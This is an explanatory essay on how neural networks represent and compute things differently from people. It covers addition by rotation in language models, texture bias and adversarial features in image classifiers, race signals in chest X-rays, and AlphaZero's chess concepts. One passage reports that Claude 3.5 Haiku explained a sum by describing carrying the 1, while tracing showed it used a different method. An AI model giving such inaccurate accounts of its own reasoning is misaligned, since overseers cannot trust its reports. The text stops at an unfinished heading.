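All these networks only did modular addition. Language models learn to add from general text, where sums do not usually wrap around, so there is less reason to expect circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) still found circles in three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

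These models represent a number roughly as a point on a helix, the shape of a spring. One part of the representation increases steadily with the size of the number, while other parts move around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 2 separates odd from even, and the one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. Last digits wrap around from 9 to 0, so they can be added as angles. Each step on the circle of 10 is 36°, so 36, which ends in 6, is at 216°, and 59, which ends in 9, is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or five steps, so the last digit of the sum is 5.

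Circles may also make the sums more accurate. On a line from 0 to 99, 95 and 96 are so close together that a small error could confuse them, whereas on the circle of 10 they are 36° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for this reason, and preliminary tests on GPT-J support the idea.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by replacing a number's representation during a calculation. For example, they could give a model 20 + 59 but replace its representation of 20 with the one that the helix formula predicts for 36. If the model uses the helix, its score for 95 should rise. In GPT-J, such replacements raised the score for the new correct answer by up to 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the model's real representation. A formula that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.1.

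Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention in roughly layers 9 to 14 brings the two helices together at the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They think the middle step uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but they could not isolate it, so the evidence for rotation in language models is incomplete for the addition step itself.

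The evidence for rotation is strongest in a model that gets nearly a fifth of the sums wrong. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, perhaps because its layers work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses at once.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues go further in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), arguing that language models have no single procedure for arithmetic. They say a model solves sums with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb. They classify one neuron, for example, partly by its response to results from 4 to 6. The answers it promotes most strongly include "5", "05" and "005".

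The two accounts may be more similar than they seem. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a rule of thumb when studied alone, but it could be one of many neurons reading the circle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well circles and lines describe GPT-J's most important neurons by replacing the neurons' inputs with values from a fitted formula. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values, so it may also use rules that do not fit the helix. Such rules would make errors harder to anticipate, since a model could be reliable on one group of sums and poor on a similar one.

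### What happens to the carried 1

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it does this with a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a model with a more readable approximation. One group of features responds to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and activates another group that represents a total near 92. A separate feature works like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums: it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and activates a feature for totals ending in 5.

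No step in this account carries a 1, and a simplified version shows how the method could work without carrying. If the total is near 92 and ends in 5, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate gives the right tens digit as long as it is less than 5 away from the true total. If the true total were 95 but the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a schoolchild who forgot to carry would write. An operator who saw that answer would probably assume that the network had failed to carry a 1, when the actual cause was an inaccurate estimate.

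When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced its answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the question had not prompted it to switch to the school method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without that guidance. The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking its arithmetic would not reveal that the model used a different method.

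The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. It appeared to add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to reach 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This result is better evidence of a general procedure than a correct answer to 36 + 59 would be, because the problem probably appears in this form only rarely in the training data. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

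### How strange is it?

Adding 7 and 8 by rotation is unusual, but it isn't foreign to human thought. Mathematicians have long used the method, and anyone who can read a clock face can follow it, though few people would carry it out with cosines.

Some of the apparent strangeness also comes from researchers' tools. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing multiplication with mathematics suited to addition. With a modulus of 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 and 6 are the remainders of 3² and 3³, adding the exponents gives the remainder of their product, 12, which is the same as that of 3⁵, or 5. When the paper arranges the numbers by exponent, the network's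 activity falls into a few clear frequencies, and multiplication turns out to be addition of exponents on a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are circular too. On a car's mileage counter, the units wheel repeats every 10 miles and the tens wheel every 100, the same periods as two of the circles in the helix. When the units wheel passes 9, the counter carries by advancing the tens wheel. A language model whose circle of 100 already holds the whole two-digit number may not need this carry.

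How a model adds two numbers may depend on how it receives them. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied take in a number such as 59 as a single unit of text. Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, receives the 5 and the 9 separately and must combine them. Carrying would be more useful there, so the way engineers divide up a model's text may explain whether it carries.

The detailed evidence comes from three mid-sized models and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. The evidence from Haiku partly supports the helix account, since the line and the circle of 10 would supply the rough size and exact last digit that Haiku computes. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, so larger models may add differently. A higher score on sums would not show whether a larger model still adds this way.

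## What do image classifiers use that people do not?

Researchers show people and image classifiers the same images, alter the images, and compare how the answers change. They cannot check a classifier against known methods, as they can with a network that does addition, because nobody can write down how people recognise a cat.

### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images difficult. Counting how often they agree is a poor test of this, because two accurate observers will agree on most images even if their mistakes are unrelated. *Error consistency*, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed for comparing people with networks, corrects for this using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

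κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on the same images.

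A κ of 0.19 is an imprecise estimate if it comes from few images. With 160 images, as in one simulation in *Beyond accuracy*, a rough 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.4. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this problem. The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If one observer calls a dog a wolf and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

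Recent figures still show a gap between people and machines. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests image models on unfamiliar kinds of images, found κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) studied grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. It found an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The pair who agreed least therefore had about the same κ as the least human-like models in *LAION-C* had with people, although the tasks were different.

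Greater accuracy did not guarantee more human-like errors. SigLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, was more accurate than people at grouping, but the correlation between its successes and the share of people who got each item right was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that also accepts images. These correlations measure whether people and models tend to fail on the same items, but not why they fail.

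### A cat with an elephant's skin

In an ordinary photograph, an object's shape and surface texture both indicate what it is, so a correct label does not show which of them a network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a *cue-conflict* test that separates the two. The researchers used software to repaint pictures with the surface patterns of other pictures, producing 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images.

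Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The networks had correctly identified all the original objects and textures, so a failure to recognise the objects in normal photographs does not explain why their answers matched the texture more often.

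Geirhos and colleagues traced this preference partly to the training images. They cited a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which are too small to contain the outline of a cat. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Because local patterns were enough to do fairly well, training put little pressure on the network to learn overall shapes.

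They then replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the resulting images. The new network classified images by shape 81% of the time in the cue-conflict test and was more accurate than the standard version under most kinds of distortion. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Texture was useful for classifying those photographs, even though people rely on it less.

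Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They argue that the supposed texture in the cue-conflict images also contained colours and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture answer. People answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The objection about backgrounds has independent support from *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), in which ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the background changed from plain white to the full texture.

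Burgert and colleagues also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one it relies on most. They measured reliance by suppressing one cue at a time in 800 photographs, which they showed to networks and to 20 people. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt the object's overall shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the shapes of its parts as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to grey. People chose their answers from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

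The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

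The standard ResNet-50's fall to 27.6% accuracy when 36 tiles were shuffled is good evidence that it needed local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, as well as texture. Each tile keeps its texture, so shuffling should barely have affected a model that recognised objects by texture alone.

The test removes more of the shape information than of the texture, though. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. The standard network may therefore depend on texture more than its 79.5% suggests. Shuffling also adds straight edges between tiles, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to the missing shape.

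The two experiments led to different conclusions about what the standard ResNet-50 uses, but both showed that it differs from people. Burgert and colleagues also show that training can change how much a convolutional network differs from people, since better training more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when they disrupted local shape. CLIP kept very nearly the same share of its accuracy as people did, but this does not prove that it uses the same strategy.

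Relying on shape isn't always better. When Burgert and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 design on aerial and satellite images, it relied more on texture, which is a sensible way to tell a field from a residential area. On most of the medical collections with colour images, it depended heavily on colour, which can matter in diagnosing skin disease. A network that copied people's preference for shape in everyday photographs might do worse on such images.

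### Patterns too faint to see

Unlike smoothing and shuffling, the alteration that made a network label a dog an ostrich was too small for people to notice. Researchers call an image altered in this way an *adversarial example*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are often responding to patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. Many had previously treated adversarial examples as malfunctions.

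A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the right label. A useful feature is *robust* if it still helps after the worst small change anyone could make to the image, and *non-robust* if such a change can make it misleading. Ordinary training leads a classifier to use both kinds, since using either lowers the loss.

A pattern can be useful to an image classifier but invisible to people. Suppose photographs of cats and dogs differ on average by one unit of brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, in each of 10,000 pixels. Some pixels are brighter in cats and others are darker. If a pixel typically varies by 20 units from one photograph to the next, no single pixel is much help. But if a network adds the brightness of the pixels that are brighter in cats and subtracts that of the others, its totals for cats and dogs differ by 10,000 on average. If the pixels vary independently, the typical random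 variation in each total is only 20 × √10,000 = 2,000.

A threshold halfway between the two averages would then sort more than 99% of the photographs correctly. But changing each pixel of an average dog photograph by one unit, which nobody would notice, would give it the same total as an average cat photograph. Real pixels do not vary independently, so actual features are more complicated than this.

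Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks learn such features by building a training set that looks mislabelled. For each photograph in an existing training set, such as one of a dog, they picked another category, such as "cat", and adjusted the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the photograph as a cat. It still looked like a dog to a person, but they labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on the altered images and their new labels, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

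The new network learned something useful from the small changes, which suggests they were not meaningless noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when Ilyas and colleagues had chosen the new categories at random. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original images scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with fewer categories, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a normally trained one.

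In a second version of the experiment, each category had a fixed replacement label, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". A network that learned what the pictures visibly showed would call ordinary dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. Instead, the new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. It must have learned from the faint patterns that the pixel changes had added, and these could only have helped it recognise real cats if ordinary photographs of cats contain similar patterns.

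Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, which helps to explain why an image that fools one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered using a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered images.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had built adversarial examples that do not use helpful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, because a network should be able to build good general representations from useful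 features alone.

The patterns a classifier uses are not necessarily alien to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, the network relies on easily disturbed details of familiar things.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails will make sense to people but leave out part of what determined the label. A complete explanation would have to include patterns that people cannot see. They think that making explanations both complete and understandable requires training networks to rely on features people can use too.

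### Race in a chest X-ray

Patterns that people cannot see in medical scans can reveal facts about a patient that are unrelated to the diagnosis. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans, a task radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible.

Gichoya and colleagues measured accuracy with the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays from the same source as the training images, ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. On X-rays from other hospitals, its AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.98. AUCs for chest CT scans were between 0.87 and 0.96 per patient, and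 the AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

Other differences between the groups, such as body size, do not seem to explain the networks' results. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, the patients' recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size gave only 0.65. Suppressing the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays.

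These tests ruled out each factor as a complete explanation, but disease may still play some part. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75.

They also divided each X-ray into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference, so the signal is spread widely. They report that in most cases one square alone was almost as good as the whole image. That seems overstated, because *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preliminary version of the study, gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88 for single squares in the top row but only 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row.

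Later researchers found more of the information that classifiers use to predict race from X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes a study that predicted race from the number of pixels at each level of grey, without their locations. The paper also identifies the patient's position during the X-ray as a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, concludes that the predictions come largely from non-biological differences.

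The patient's position alone cannot account for the result. In the data used in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back, rather than back to front, in 75.9% of images of White patients and 68.9% of images of Black patients. Guessing race from this difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.535. The study also found possible anatomical cues, including the height of the collarbones, but its panel of experts warned that a difference in bone might reflect nutrition or environment as much as biology.

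### Does the network use what it can detect?

A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic network contains information about race. They froze the weights of a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so race could be read from the network's representation, but the original final layer might have ignored it.

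*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* reports that race was about as easy to read from networks trained to detect a single disease as from one trained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. This suggests that training on disease added little information about race, and that the networks learned a racial shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that chest X-ray classifiers do use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 versions of the classifiers and measured how easily they could predict a patient's demographic group from each one, and how unequally it missed disease across groups. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71 for race when the classifiers looked for fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age on X-rays with no disease label. Yang and colleagues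 take this as confirmation of shortcut use, though they acknowledge that a network may contain demographic information without using it. A correlation across models also cannot exclude a common cause, such as differences in how hospitals take or label X-rays of different groups.

A network can also make unequal errors when it is equally good at recognising disease in every group. Suppose its scores are 0.1 higher for one group than for another, among sick and healthy patients alike. It still ranks the sick above the healthy equally well within each group, so the AUCs are the same. But if the hospital uses a single threshold, more healthy patients in the first group will get a false alarm.

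Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, studied 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, none of the models had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups. But in one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false-alarm rates between the groups, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease in question. In the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6.

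The same pattern appeared when the part of the model that processes images had random weights and only the final classifier was trained. Such gaps can therefore arise even when a network has not learned to recognise race. Hospitals might be able to reduce them by adjusting the threshold instead of retraining the model, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this.

### Useful signal or accident of the data?

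A signal that people cannot see may still be a sound basis for a decision. Poplin and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists this alongside similar findings for age, smoking and blood pressure. A network that detects early signs of heart disease in the eye could be valuable even if no doctor can identify those signs, but one that recognises which clinic took the photograph would be much less useful.

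Testing a network on data from elsewhere helps separate these cases. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and still worked on videos from other institutions. Hearts differ with age and sex, so a real biological signal is plausible. Race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. Further experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

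A signal can pass this test and still be an accident of how the data were collected, if other datasets share the same quirk. Race predictions from chest X-rays did transfer between hospitals, but hospitals may position patients or set their machines in similar ways. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs from the same collections they trained on, so the faint patterns might belong to cats in general or only reflect how those collections were made.

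Changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter chose a separate threshold for each X-ray position, which reduced the difference between race groups in how often a model missed disease. This suggests that part of the difference came from how technicians took the images. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the results fairer.

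A correction that works in one hospital may fail in another. Yang and colleagues compared the fairness of their models on familiar and new data for 16 combinations of disease and patient group. In five of them, models that were fairer on the familiar data tended to be less fair on the new data. The models from which demographic information was hardest to extract were often the fairest in new settings.

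A radiologist cannot catch this kind of problem by looking at the X-ray, because the signal is invisible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one leading model had consistently larger gaps between demographic groups than radiologists did, so a hospital cannot assume that the model's errors will resemble those of its staff. The hospital can compare the model's error rates across groups of its own patients only if it records each patient's group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend including race in medical image collections for this reason.

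## What do superhuman game programs know, and what do they miss?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game, on 10 March, surprised the expert commentators.

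AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol was move 37. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional who had already lost to AlphaGo, as saying that the move went against all conventional teaching. Lee had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

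A program that only imitated people would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo could estimate how rarely people would choose the move and still play it, because one part of the program predicted human moves and another chose which move to play.

### How a program picks an unlikely move

AlphaGo's *policy network* gives each possible move a probability, and its *value network* predicts the winner from a given position. Both feed into a *tree search*, which looks ahead by following possible moves and replies, one branch at a time. Programs of this kind choose which move to explore next with a rule such as

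score = average value + c × probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

The average value summarises how good the positions reached through that move have looked so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A visit is one pass of the search, and the constant c sets how much the policy network's first guess counts.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times, trying each of two moves 9 times. If the first move has a probability of 0.4, its bonus is 0.4 × 10 / 10 = 0.4. If the second has a probability of 1 in 10,000, its bonus is 0.0001. The search will choose the second move over the first only if its average value is about 0.4 higher, which is a large gap on this scale. A move's bonus shrinks as it collects visits, so its average value gradually matters more than its initial probability. When the search ends, the program usually plays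 the move it has visited most.

Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome its low probability. That value came partly from the value network and partly from quick simulated play to the end of the game.

AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against an earlier version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 a few months before.

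AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how it trains. A network with random weights plays against itself, using tree search to choose its moves. The training program then adjusts the weights to bring the policy output closer to the search's move probabilities and the value output closer to the game's result. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The improved network then guides the next search. McGrath and colleagues repeated the adjustment a million times, and nothing in the objective rewarded human-like play.

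### Familiar ideas in AlphaZero

AlphaZero was trained without any human games, but McGrath and colleagues found many human chess ideas in its network. They wrote each idea as a formula that gives a number for any position. One of the simplest gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with human-written rules for judging king safety, mobility and threats.

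For each idea, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, to predict the output of that idea's formula. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For many ideas, the probes were much more accurate on the trained network than on the raw board or a network with random weights, so training had made the information easier to extract.

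AlphaZero also came to value the pieces much as people do. McGrath and colleagues predicted its evaluation of a position from the difference in the number of pieces of each type, and after 128,000 training steps the weights were close to the values that beginners learn. Material became important early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. A version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against one trained for 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, attributed this to the later version valuing the pieces more accurately.

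A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it, as with race in the diagnostic chest X-ray networks. The link between human concepts and AlphaZero's value output is better evidence of use, though still a correlation. Most of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers remained unexplained. Stockfish's measure of threats also became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger.

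AlphaZero's choice of first move in chess narrowed during training, while the choice in recorded human games widened over time. The untrained network gave the 20 possible first moves nearly equal probability, and training reduced this to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. In human games, the equivalent number rose from 1.3 before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include games from early in training, when it played poorly.

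AlphaZero does not have one fixed style. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared the four networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening where many players consider two replies equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply 86% and 89%. An operator who had learned to predict one network would often be wrong about another.

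### Searching for ideas people do not have

A probe can only find ideas that somebody has already put into a formula. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for other ideas by starting from AlphaZero's choices. They searched for *concept vectors* that could explain why it chose one plan over another. A concept vector is a direction in the network's representation that corresponds to a unit of knowledge.

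From a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's internal numbers at each step of both kinds of line. They then looked for a vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of internal numbers for the preferred and inferior lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If z⁺ is (3, 1, 2) and z⁻ is (1, 1, 3), the vector (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1, so it separates the lines using only the first number. In practice the scores must differ by some margin, or a vector of zeros would qualify. Minimising the sum keeps most entries at zero, which helps keep irrelevant information out of the vector. The problem is *convex*, which means that if no small change can improve a solution, that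 solution is the best overall.

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. To focus on advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or described familiar ideas, so Schut and colleagues filtered them by testing whether another program could learn from them. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions where the vector also separated the preferred line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

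For the second filter, Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games into the network and found the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept vector only if a combination of AlphaZero's directions always reproduced it more closely than a combination of the same number of human directions. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 initial vectors would survive both filters.

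The novelty filter is based on what people have played, which is narrower than what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely use it, perhaps because it is too risky in a timed game against a human. The filter could count such an idea as new.

### Moving a bishop to the wrong square first

One surviving concept includes a position where White has to choose a square for a bishop. A grandmaster put it on e3, where it develops naturally and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put it on g5, where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

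Black's pawn has moved and the king behind it is less safe, though White has no other apparent gain. A few moves later, White gives up a queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together. White has no immediate checkmate and continues to develop. White stands better after this exchange, but would be losing if Black's pawn were not on h6.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common. This is the difficulty with a *machine-specific concept*, a reusable unit of information in a network that people have no ready name for.

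### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn these concepts from examples alone. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player received a different set of three or four concepts and first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts, without being told which concept each puzzle belonged to.

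A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. That total appears to count the first set twice, because the players saw it again while studying.

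All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. But the third player gained only two puzzles and the fourth only one, so slightly easier puzzles in the final test could explain either gain. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept is one observation, those results imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain may still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

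In addition, no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, a comparison that Schut and colleagues had used with the student program. The players may therefore have learned specific concepts, or only that the answer was likely to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but argue that elite players look for such moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

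Scoring players by how often they chose AlphaZero's move measures how well they anticipated the program rather than how much their chess improved. Another move might have been nearly as good, and a player might have chosen AlphaZero's move for a different reason. But anticipation is the more relevant skill for an operator. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, some of the best players in the world still failed to predict its move in 27 of 51 puzzles.

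### What Go players learned

Studies of Go cover many more players, over several years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues found more innovation in the opening and better moves in human games from 2018 to 2021. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Decision quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

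A natural experiment suggests that the programs caused the improvement. Some players had no access to the new software while serving in the South Korean army, and they did not improve significantly, unlike players who had it. Army service may also have left them less time to practise, but they still provide a kind of control group, which the grandmaster study lacked.

Some of the improvement may be imitation. *Hybrid social learning* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed human matches from the past 300 years. Its choices matched the players' moves more often in later matches, with a steep rise from 2017. A player can copy a program's opening without understanding it, and the copied moves will look like innovation because they are new to human play. Copying still makes the program's choices less strange to other players. AlphaGo's estimate of 1 in 10,000 was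 for people who had never trained with such a program, so it may not hold for players today.

### A ring of stones

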